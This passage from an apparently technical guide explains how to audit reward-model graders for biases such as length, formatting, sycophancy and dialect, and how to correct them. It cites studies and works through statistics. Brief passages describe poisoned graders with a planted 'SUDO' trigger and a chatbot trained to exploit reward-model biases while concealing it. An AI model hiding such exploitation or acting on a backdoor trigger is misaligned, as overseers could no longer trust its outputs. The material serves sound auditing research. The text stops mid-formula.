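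A more informative version is to send disputed pairs to both the original labellers and a second group following a careful protocol. If the original labellers agree with the grader and the second group doesn't, labeller bias is the likely cause. If both groups disagree with the grader, the bias probably came from somewhere else.

A company could also combine the first two designs. Suppose two groups of labellers judge the same pairs, and the company trains a grader for every combination of group and base model. It then measures each grader's bonus for length:

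| | Labels from group 1 | Labels from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Base model B | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Changing the labellers moves the bonus by 0.4, and changing the base model moves it by 0.2. Training each combination several times would show whether differences of that size could be due to chance. But even the lowest bonus is 0.3, and the cause of that can't be determined from the table. Both groups of labellers might prefer longer responses, both base models might be biased towards them, or the longer responses in the training pairs might really have been better. The company would still need reference labels to tell which. None of the studies described here crossed base models with labellers in this way.

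### How much of the bias comes from people

Shapira and colleagues make the strongest case that human labels are the main source of grader bias. They argue that when a grader consistently favours agreement, it reflects the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that people more often preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for structure also fit this view, because people favoured structured answers about as much as the graders did. In the experiment with bold text and lists, a few hundred biased labels were enough to bias a grader.

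*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang et al. that annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A grader's bias towards conventional answers may therefore come from both its labellers and its base model.

Other evidence shows that graders have biases their labellers lack. Reward models chose longer answers and jargon far more often than people did, and graders trained on the same labels differed depending on their base model. Shapira and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out such biases, because it assumes ideal conditions, in which the base model would no longer affect the grader. Christian and colleagues found that it still did after training on tens or even hundreds of thousands of pairs.

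The likely source of bias therefore differs by feature. A preference for lists may well come from people, while the extra preference for length and jargon probably comes from elsewhere. People are also a plausible source of the reward models' bias towards sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues take this as support for replacing human feedback with written rules or model-based oversight. But the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering answer far more often than people did, so replacing labellers with models like these could make sycophancy worse.

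## Auditing a grader for suspected biases

A company that suspects its grader of favouring headings, flattery or one group's opinions can test for each bias separately. The tests take little effort compared with training a new grader, but they all need a standard to compare the scores with.

### Choosing an independent standard

The standard can't come from the people whose labels trained the grader, because the grader may have copied their biases. If they and the grader both choose the response with headings 70% of the time when two responses are equally good, comparing their choices will show no bias.

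A company can instead recruit a reference panel, a small group of people who make reference labels for the audit pairs. They should not have worked on the training labels, and it helps if they don't know which feature is being tested. If the panel chooses the response with headings 55% of the time, the grader's 70% is 15 percentage points too high.

For some features, a written rule can serve as the standard. If the company's guidelines rule out formatting as a reason for choosing a response, the grader should prefer the formatted version of an answer about half the time. Whatever the standard, the company should decide before the audit how large a difference it will act on, because it is easy to justify a 15-point gap after seeing it.

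### The Alternative Annotator Test

A company may also want to know whether an LLM judge can replace human labellers at all. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, compare how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining people.
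3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

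The recommended allowance is 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.2 when they are experts.

Suppose the judge agrees with the others better than the person does on 15 of 100 items, the person does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 90% and the person 85%. An allowance of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 75%, which the judge beats by three standard errors. Without the allowance, its lead would be only one standard error, too small to count as a win.

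Passing the test justifies using the judge instead of recruiting one more labeller from the same group for the same task. In 2025, Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them, given the right prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbot conversations, a task close to what a preference grader does.

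The test needs the same people to label many items each, but commercial labelling is often split among many people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. On MultiPref, human agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement was 0.72, so agreement could fall by about 0.07. Swapping in a label from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33.

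Across 20 datasets, the 18 models in that study passed the test 35% of the time with a standard prompt and 47% of the time with each model's best prompt. One dataset had known correct answers, and people were right on 94% of its items. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore seems to work well when most labellers are right.

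### Why a shared bias passes

Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, a judge gets the best possible score by always giving the labellers' majority answer, which is a problem if the majority is biased. Suppose three labellers judge 100 pairs of responses and always choose the response with headings, which is the wrong choice in 50 pairs. A judge that does the same ties with every labeller on every pair and passes, while a judge that always chooses the correct response agrees with the labellers on only 50 pairs and fails. Omar and colleagues state that their version of the test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the labellers.

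A variant for companies with one trusted expert avoids this problem. It compares the judge with ordinary labellers by how well each matches the expert. In an audit, the reference panel's labels can replace the expert's, so a judge gains nothing by sharing the labellers' bias.

Even with good reference labels, the allowance can hide a bias. A judge that is as good as the labellers except for errors caused by headings on 5% of pairs can still pass with an allowance of 10 to 20 points. Reinforcement learning could then train a model to exploit that weakness on every prompt. Each suspected bias therefore needs its own test, even if the judge passes a general test of agreement.

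### Testing counterfactual pairs

The most direct test uses counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. If the grader consistently scores one version higher, the cause must be that feature or something that changed along with it.

Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate, because a script can remove the headings from the sourdough answer and leave every other word in place. Changing the length, tone or dialect requires rewriting the answer, usually with a language model, and this nearly always changes something else. For example, a model that lengthens the answer may add a useful warning about mould, which a grader should reward.

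*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examined graders for AI-generated images using sets of pictures meant to differ only in the race or gender of the person shown, but the pictures often also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or the background.

Three precautions help. The company can rewrite each response twice, once with more of the feature and once with less, and compare the two rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. It can include some rewrites that leave the feature alone, to measure how much rewriting by itself moves the scores. It can also have people read the pairs without telling them the purpose, and discard any pair in which they notice another difference that matters.

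An audit for dialect bias should include readers who speak the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared reward models' choices on texts in mainstream English and in African American Language, and found that the choice sometimes flipped. In one example, the only change is from "respect" to "respeck". If a grader scores that version lower, it may be penalising the dialect or what looks like a spelling mistake. A fluent speaker can judge whether anyone would write the sentence that way.

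Sometimes the company can change the prompt and leave the response alone, so that rewriting the response can't cause a difference in scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic detail in the prompt and found that a Skywork-Reward-V2 grader scored the same response systematically higher when that detail was white or male.

The effect of such a difference depends on how the company uses the scores. If every response to one prompt gains 0.2 points, their order doesn't change, so training that only compares responses to the same prompt is unaffected. But a filter that discards every response below a fixed score will discard more responses to the other prompt. The researchers also found that the grader preferred responses tailored to the prompt's demographic detail. This preference does affect training that compares responses to the same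 prompt, because it changes which response scores highest.

### How many pairs, and how large an effect

If the grader prefers the version with headings in 60% of pairs, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

where n is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs the margin is about 10 points, so the true rate could be close to 50%. With 400 it is about 5 points, which puts the rate between 55% and 65%. Halving the margin again takes 1,600 pairs.

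These figures assume the pairs are independent. Ten rewrites of each of 40 answers make 400 pairs, but they give less information than rewrites of 400 different answers. Comparing the grader with a panel also takes more pairs, because the panel's rate has its own margin of error. If the two rates come from separate sets of 400 pairs, the margin on the difference is about 7 points. The margin is usually smaller if the grader and panel judge the same pairs.

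The company should also measure how far the scores differ, since even a tiny bonus for headings can decide every pair that is otherwise identical. It can compare the difference with the effect of a real fault. Suppose adding headings raises the score by 0.4 points on average, while inserting a factual error lowers it by 0.3. A wrong answer with headings will tend to outscore a correct one without them. If the error instead lowers the score by 3 points, the same bonus will rarely matter unless two answers are almost equally good.

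The company can check this by adding headings only to the wrong answer. If the grader chooses correctly 95% of the time when neither answer has headings and 80% of the time when only the wrong one does, the headings lower its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

### Regressing scores on features

Writing counterfactual pairs for dozens of features takes time. A regression can first estimate how strongly each feature goes with higher scores in data the company already has. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, divide features into those that training is meant to reward, which they call target features, and those a grader may learn by accident, which they call spoiler features. They then fit

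score = baseline for the pair + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline accounts for whatever the two responses share, including the prompt. The coefficient β, called the feature imprint, estimates how much the score differs between a response with the feature and one without it when the other listed features are the same.

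They applied this to Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset of 160,800 preference pairs and to a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 others, including eloquence, positive tone and refusal. To see what the dataset had added, they compared the reward model with an earlier version trained only on other data.

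The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In the earlier version, an eloquent but harmful response would on average score 1.40 + 0.85 = 2.25 points above a plain, harmless one, if their other features were the same. In the later version, it would score 2.09 − 0.81 = 1.28 points below. Training largely had the intended effect, though eloquence still raised scores.

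An imprint may reflect real quality rather than bias. For example, eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the 19 features don't capture, and eloquence's weight in the regression would then partly reflect that quality. The company can fit a similar model to its reference panel's choices, look for features with far more weight in the grader than in the panel, and test those features with counterfactual pairs. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues dropped any feature that the others could predict too well.

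The dataset also contained many doubtful labels. The later version scored the labellers' choice higher in 74% of pairs, up from 57%, though in 8% of pairs it disagreed with the human label where the earlier version had agreed. When both versions disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when both versions agreed with it. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be labelling mistakes, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias. The researchers warn that using one language model to check another can be circular. A reference panel could relabel a sample of these pairs to find out.

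Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style. They checked that the meaning stayed similar and analysed only responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell by three percentage points, to 71%. Of the features they examined, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small. A 13% increase in the odds would raise a 10% risk of a new error to about 11%.

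### Comparing groups of people

A grader may also match some people's views better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* tested seven public reward models for this, using US opinion surveys that covered 493 questions and 60 social groups. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. The researchers then turned the scores into percentages and compared them with each group's answers.

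Suppose a question has three ordered answers, which a reward model scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The standard conversion makes each percentage proportional to exp(score), which gives 50%, 30% and 20%. If a group's answers split 20%, 30% and 50%, then 30% of the total has to move two steps to make them match, a distance of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is

1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70

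A weakness of this measure is that it depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. If another reward model gives the same answers scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, it ranks them identically, but its alignment with the group is only 0.58. Some of the differences between reward models may therefore come from this spread. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model.

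The order of the groups is more informative. In the survey data, the reward models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, and on average they best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. But this pattern could arise without any bias towards those groups, because a reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. An auditor can check for this by calculating the alignment of a hypothetical grader that scores all answers equally. If that grader produces the same order, the order is only weak evidence of what the reward models prefer.

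Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's judgements of chatbot responses instead of their survey answers. They took PRISM, in which more than 1,500 people scored responses to their own prompts, and turned the scores into preference pairs. They measured how often each of nine reward models preferred the same response as the person who had scored them, then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

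| How they grouped people | Gap in agreement, in percentage points | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |

Across all nine attributes, 58 of the 81 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four. But the p-values are probably too small, because each person contributed many pairs and the test treated every pair as independent. Large gaps can also arise by chance, because averages for small groups are unstable. One reward model had a 10.1-point gap between religions that wasn't statistically significant.

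Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of labellers may explain the gaps. But developers rarely document who labelled their data, and the groups in PRISM also wrote different prompts and judged different responses. Some groups may also have been less consistent. Suppose the grader agrees with one group 62% of the time and with a second group 66% of the time. If members of the first group agree with one another 65% of the time and members of the second 80%, the grader serves the second group worse, even though it agrees with that group more often. An audit should therefore have both groups judge the same pairs and report how often members of each group agree with one another.

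Pooling labellers can also hide differences between groups. Omar and colleagues tested judges on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, whose labellers fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed on the pooled labellers, but three of them failed among Latino labellers, so only one passed in every group.

A simpler test compares average scores between groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences in all eight reward models it tested, and most showed a similar pattern. It suggests that similar training data and methods led to a systematic bias. A real difference in the quality or subject of the texts would produce the same pattern, so an auditor who finds such a gap should repeat the test with counterfactual pairs.

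### Checking named sub-scores

Some graders give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled most of the Skywork pairs, combines 19 such scores into its final score. A sub-score may not measure the quality it is named after, so having these scores doesn't necessarily make an audit easier.

An independent researcher's informal audit tested whether each of the 19 sub-scores could predict people's choices. To pass, a sub-score had to be higher for the chosen response in at least 65% of pairs, by a meaningful and statistically significant amount. On 800 pairs from the helpful-and-harmless dataset, only one passed, and the helpfulness score was higher for the chosen response in 43% of pairs. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on pairs built from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings.

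The same sub-scores can pass on one dataset and fail on another because the datasets test different things. The first mixes pairs in which people chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one, and a harmless refusal may deserve a low score for helpfulness. Predicting people's overall choices is also a poor test of some sub-scores. A perfect measure of verbosity would fail that test if people didn't consistently prefer either longer or shorter answers.

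The researcher therefore built pairs from HelpSteer2 that differed by at least two points in one rated quality and by at most one point in each of the others. The verbosity score identified the more verbose response in 95% of these pairs, though it had matched people's choices in only 39% of the helpful-and-harmless pairs. The complexity score had matched people's choices in 38% of the helpful-and-harmless pairs and identified the more complex response in 86% of the new pairs, but that test had only 35 pairs.

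The helpfulness score was less convincing. When responses differed mainly in helpfulness, it was right 67% of the time, while four other sub-scores were right 71% or 72%. Those differences could be chance, since there were about 200 pairs. But the helpfulness and correctness scores also correlated at 0.94 across responses, so they provide little separate information.

The audit lists sub-scores called "engagement" and "depth", which aren't among the names ArmoRM's developers give its outputs, so some names may be attached to the wrong scores. This doesn't affect how many sub-scores passed, but it makes the results for individual sub-scores less certain. The five sub-scores that share names with HelpSteer2's ratings, including helpfulness, verbosity and complexity, are probably more reliable.

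A company with its own sub-scores should first confirm which output each name refers to. It should then test each sub-score on pairs that differ mainly in the named quality, and check that the sub-score stays roughly constant when other qualities change.

### What an audit report should record

Someone who wasn't involved in the audit should be able to repeat it from the report, which needs to include:

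- the exact version of the grader, its base model and the source of its training labels
- who was on the reference panel, what instructions they followed and how often they agreed
- how the company made its counterfactual pairs, how many it discarded and why
- for each feature, how often the grader and the panel preferred it, the average difference in the grader's scores, and the margins of error
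- every feature and group tested, including those that showed no bias
- the difference the company had decided in advance to act on.

The fifth item matters because testing 20 harmless features at the 5% level will, on average, produce one "significant" bias by chance. A reader who sees only that result can't tell that it came from 20 tests. The list also shows which biases nobody tested for, and finding those takes different methods.

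If the company uses the grader to filter data, the report should also cover what the grader discards. *Bias at the End of the Score* points out that selecting data with a biased grader applies a demographically skewed filter, even if nobody intends one. Filtering can strengthen a preference for length in the same way.

The company should therefore record the discard rate for each feature and group, and keep the discarded labels. Suppose the grader discards 10% of 5,000 choices of the longer response and 30% of 5,000 choices of the shorter one. The filter may be biased, or more of the choices of the shorter response may have been mistakes. To find out, the reference panel can judge a random sample of the discarded pairs without seeing the original labels. If the panel agrees with the labeller on 40% of the sampled pairs where the labeller chose the shorter response, the filter has removed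 about 600 correct labels among the 1,500 such choices it discarded.

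## Finding biases nobody thought to test for

Testing a grader against a list of suspected biases can find only those that someone has already thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series often prefers responses with three spaces between words, a bias few auditors would check for. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the same series. Besides familiar biases, it found two newer ones, a preference for particular models' styles and a sensitivity to the order of answers.

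Auditors can also miss a bias on their checklist if they test for it only on a broad mixture of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that adding list formatting to an answer changed the Skywork model's score by an average of 0.02 points on such a mixture, which is indistinguishable from zero. On requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30 points.

Discovery methods generate candidate biases automatically and then test them. The candidates can come from the labels, the grader or a benchmark.

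### Searching the labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues look for biases in preference pairs before anyone trains a grader on them. They use an embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtract one response's numbers from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

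The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such numbers down into a few features that people can name. It has 32 features for each dataset and must reconstruct each pair's original numbers from only about four of those features. This pushes each feature to represent one recurring difference, such as whether a response uses emojis.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of it. To check this, another language model reads 300 new pairs and decides which response in each fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

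They applied this to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
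| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, while Anthropic's labellers preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the grader on contradictory labels.

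The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples behind a feature. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Community Alignment's labellers were probably rejecting an irrelevant answer. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a grader trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even in answers to questions about it.

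If a dataset records who made each label, the method can also show which preferences vary from person to person. In Community Alignment, the choice between prose and lists varied most. Labellers strongly favoured lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred prose.

They also tested whether a discovered preference could guide relabelling. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The autoencoder found this pattern, but people had to decide that refusing was right. A small reward model trained on the LMArena data scored 8.9% on the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. After the researchers flipped the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, a new model trained on the data scored 46.2%,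 and accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly. Yeh and Li found that flipping doubtful labels usually did more harm than removing them, but the pairs they flagged had many different faults, while most of these had the same one.

The method does not capture everything in the labels. When used to predict people's choices, its features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for Anthropic's data, where many preferences may remain undiscovered. The researchers also left out mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Searching the labels also cannot reveal a bias that came from the base model.

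Movva and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one, in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 from theirs significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from the simpler one. The simpler method missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 of its features still added information when the researchers combined the two sets, so a company could reasonably run both.

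### Searching the grader's scores

The search that found the preference for triple spaces needs only scores from the grader. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts on 20 topics and had six open models answer them. A language model read the answers with their scores and suggested features that might explain the high ones. Another model made counterfactual pairs for each suggestion, and both the grader and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair. The search kept features that the grader favoured and the judge didn't, used a language model to generate variations on them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

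Two wrong guesses led to the discovery that the grader rewarded triple spacing. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the language model suggested that the grader rewarded spelling mistakes. Adding them lowered the score by 0.40 points on average, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

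The researchers then retested the surviving features on new prompts, using three different models to rewrite the answers. This left 17 candidates from seven topics, and a final test on unseen prompts confirmed ten. One was a preference for unsourced quotations attributed to a named official in answers about made-up events. The researchers then found that adding plausible false details to such answers raised the score by 2.5 points on average, while the judge preferred the altered version only 16% of the time. This bias is probably more dangerous than triple spacing, because chatbots often invent details but rarely triple their spaces, so training is more likely to reinforce it.

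The main weakness is that the standard of comparison is another language model, so the search will discard any bias that Claude and the grader share. Some of the confirmed biases are also debatable. One is a preference for answers that suggest believers in a conspiracy theory seek professional help if the topic is distressing them, which many people would consider good advice. With only ten findings, a company could have its reference panel judge them all.

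*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual pairs of responses that a grader has scored. It trains a language model to propose reasons why one response scored higher, then tests each reason in both directions. If the proposed reason is a confident tone, adding confidence to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing confidence from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. It then uses DPO to train the language model to favour reasons that pass both tests over reasons that don't.

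In a trial on RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, between 43% and 45% of the proposed reasons for new pairs passed both tests, compared with 38% for reasons from GPT-4o, which had no such training. Passing both tests once is weak evidence for a reason, because a false reason would do so a quarter of the time if rewriting moved scores up or down at random.

To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, filtered the proposed reasons using the rewriting tests, and grouped what was left. They found six patterns that can raise a score without making the answer better. The examples here are invented variations on the answer "Feed the starter daily."

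| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Padding | "Feed the starter daily. In other words, give it food every day." |
| Polished, expert-sounding language | "It is advisable to replenish the culture on a daily basis." |
| Repeating the user's details | "Since your starter smells of nail polish remover, feed it daily." |
| Broadening the scope | "Feed the starter daily. Spare starter also makes good pancakes." |
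| More forceful wording | "You must feed the starter daily." |
| Precise statements of uncertainty | "Feed the starter daily. This has an 85% to 90% chance of working." |

Several of these resemble known biases towards length, jargon and flattery but are specific enough to test directly. Whether they are faults depends on the answer. For example, a precise probability is useful if there is evidence for it but misleading if the chatbot made it up.

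Fifty pairs are enough to find common patterns but not rare ones. A pattern that appears in 1% of pairs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. The sample also gives only a rough idea of how common the six patterns are.

### Looking inside the grader

A sparse autoencoder can also break down a grader's internal state while it reads a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses one to study cases where a grader ranks two responses correctly, but reverses its ranking after a change that shouldn't affect which is better. The researchers made three kinds of change:

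- **Paraphrasing:** they found the words that most affected each response's score, and had GPT-4o replace them with similar ones until the ranking flipped.
- **Added phrases:** they attached a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one.
- **A planted trigger:** they studied graders with poisoned training data, in which adding a word such as "SUDO" to the prompt reverses the ranking.

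They then looked for internal features that behaved differently after the change. For example, a feature's strength might differ by 0.1 between the two original responses but by 0.9 between the altered ones. If the average shift across many pairs is this large, the researchers call the feature unstable. A small classifier that used the autoencoder's features recognised the altered pairs much better than one that used the grader's raw internal state.

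Paraphrasing can expose a grader's sensitivity to words that no auditor would have thought to list. But some of the changes may not preserve quality. One adds a warning that the response "may be harmful or misleading", which could reasonably lower its score. Another turns sympathetic advice about drinking into a breezier reply that begins with "Wow".

Finding biases inside a grader is harder without such prepared changes. *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* made an early attempt and judged its method unlikely to find misleading features across a large dataset unaided, though it suggested several improvements. Wang and colleagues also looked for internal features that wrongly raised scores, but had less success than when they searched the grader's outputs.

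### Searching a benchmark

A grader's benchmark can contain biases too. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest surface patterns and write each one as a short true-or-false code check, such as whether there are more than five list items. It runs the checks on every example and keeps the patterns that are significantly linked to the correct label in one part of the data and again in another.

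In the safety subset of RewardBench 2, this search found that apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the preferred answer. If 40% of preferred answers contained such a refusal, that ratio would mean only about 0.4% of rejected answers did. Longer answers also had an advantage in the subset where several answers are equally correct, and Markdown headers were linked to the label in the factuality subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

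Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, so the link isn't necessarily a labelling mistake. But the benchmark score can't show whether a grader detects harmful requests or just rewards apologies. Suppose a safety test has 95 harmful requests, where the refusal is correct, and five harmless ones, where it is wrong. A grader that always prefers the refusal scores 95%. A grader that tells harmful requests from harmless ones, but makes mistakes on a tenth of each, scores 90%, so a company choosing by benchmark score would pick the worse grader. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the scores would be 50% and 90%.

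A biased benchmark can therefore hide a bias and also make its removal look like a loss of accuracy. Chatbot rankings based on people's votes can have the same problem. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the 1,000 flipped labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any graders on RewardBench 2, so their results don't show which ones use these patterns. This matters because models can differ in which patterns they use. In their work on simpler text classifiers, they found ten misleading patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. One classifier relied on nine of them and another on only six. Neither relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10. Their method also only finds patterns that a short piece of code can detect, which rules out most biases of tone or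 argument.

### Planting a bias to test the audit

If an audit finds nothing, the grader may be sound or the method may be poor. To tell which, a company can give a grader a known bias and see whether the audit finds it. In the experiment with bold text and lists, a few hundred biased pairs were enough to create one. Someone outside the audit team should choose the biases, so that the team doesn't know what to look for. If the auditors find 12 of 20 planted biases, the method's detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points.

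The company also needs to count false alarms. It can shuffle the grader's scores at random among the responses to each prompt and run the audit on the shuffled scores. Any bias the audit then reports is a false alarm. If the audit of the real grader reports a bias that nobody planted, that bias may be genuine, so the company should test it on new counterfactual pairs before counting it as a false alarm.

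No method described here has passed such a test in full on a grader, but most have passed some kind of check.

| Method | Evidence that it finds real patterns | Evidence about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Its first step suggested planted biases | 7 of 17 final candidates failed on unseen prompts |
| Movva and colleagues | Features matched 60% of labellers' written explanations | Randomly chosen inactive features matched 33% |
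| He and colleagues | 43% to 45% of reasons for RM-Mistral-7B's scores passed both rewriting tests | The rest failed at least one |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Recognised pairs altered by a planted trigger | Tested on unaltered pairs as well |
| *UNMASK* | Rediscovered known shortcuts in text classifiers | Confirmed none of 13 patterns in sentiment classifiers, as expected |

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a language model can discover a planted bias. They changed a reward model's scores for responses that had headings, had lists or opened with a word such as "Sure". The language model often suggested the right feature even when random noise almost hid the change in scores, which suggests that it was partly guessing features that often matter, regardless of the scores. It might do much worse with an unusual bias. It did best when the feature was neither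 too rare nor too common among the responses. The test covered only the first step of the search, but triple spacing, which was absent from the original responses, emerged only in later rounds.

The planted trigger is a weaker test of discovery because the researchers trained their classifier on examples of altered pairs. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have no such examples.

Anthropic has run a blind test of this kind on a chatbot. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams investigated a model trained to exploit reward models' biases and conceal that it was doing so. The researchers have released a replica of the model for testing other auditing techniques. The replica is a chatbot, but a company could set up the same exercise with a grader.

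Even a blind test can include only biases that people think to plant. A high detection rate for headings and flattery is weak evidence that the test would catch something as odd as triple spacing. The planted set should therefore include rare and arbitrary features, some of which affect only one kind of prompt, and the company should report the detection rate for those separately.

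## Correcting an inherited bias

A company can correct a biased grader by changing the labels, the training or the finished grader. Corrections at later stages usually take fewer resources. New labels require people's time and another training run, while a correction to a finished grader may need only a few hundred examples. But only new labels add evidence about which responses are better. They also won't remove a preference that came from the base model, so it helps to know the source of the bias first.

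### Changing the labels

The easiest change is to the labelling instructions, for example by adding a rule like NVIDIA's, which favours the shorter of two tied responses. Little published research seems to change only the instructions and then measure the grader's bias. The closest evidence comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, where Liu and colleagues got much better graders from a strict labelling protocol. But they changed the instructions and the tools together, and they measured accuracy rather than bias.

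Adding labellers who don't share a bias dilutes it. If the current labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time and new ones choose it 50% of the time, an equal mix of the two groups chooses it 55% of the time. The grader's bonus for length then falls from 0.41 to 0.20. Recruits won't help if the bias comes from the strain of the work, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest it might, because they could develop it too.

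Relabelling has the clearest before-and-after result. In the LMArena experiment, flipping 1,000 labels greatly improved a grader's safety score. That bias was unusually easy to isolate, however, and relabelling can create a new bias if the company chooses the pairs badly. Suppose the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs are equally good, and the longer one won 600 times. The company sends only those 600 pairs to careful labellers, who choose the longer response half the time. The longer response now wins 300 of the 1,000 pairs, and the grader learns a penalty of 0.85 for length. The company should instead relabel a random sample of all pairs that differ in the feature, whichever response won.

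None of the studies described here compares these three remedies on the same data. A company could compare them by randomly splitting a batch of pairs into three parts, applying a different remedy to each part, and training a small grader on each.

### Estimating the bias during training

Ferrara and colleagues leave the labels alone and add a bias term for each labeller to the Bradley–Terry formula:

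P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B + bias × (a − b))))

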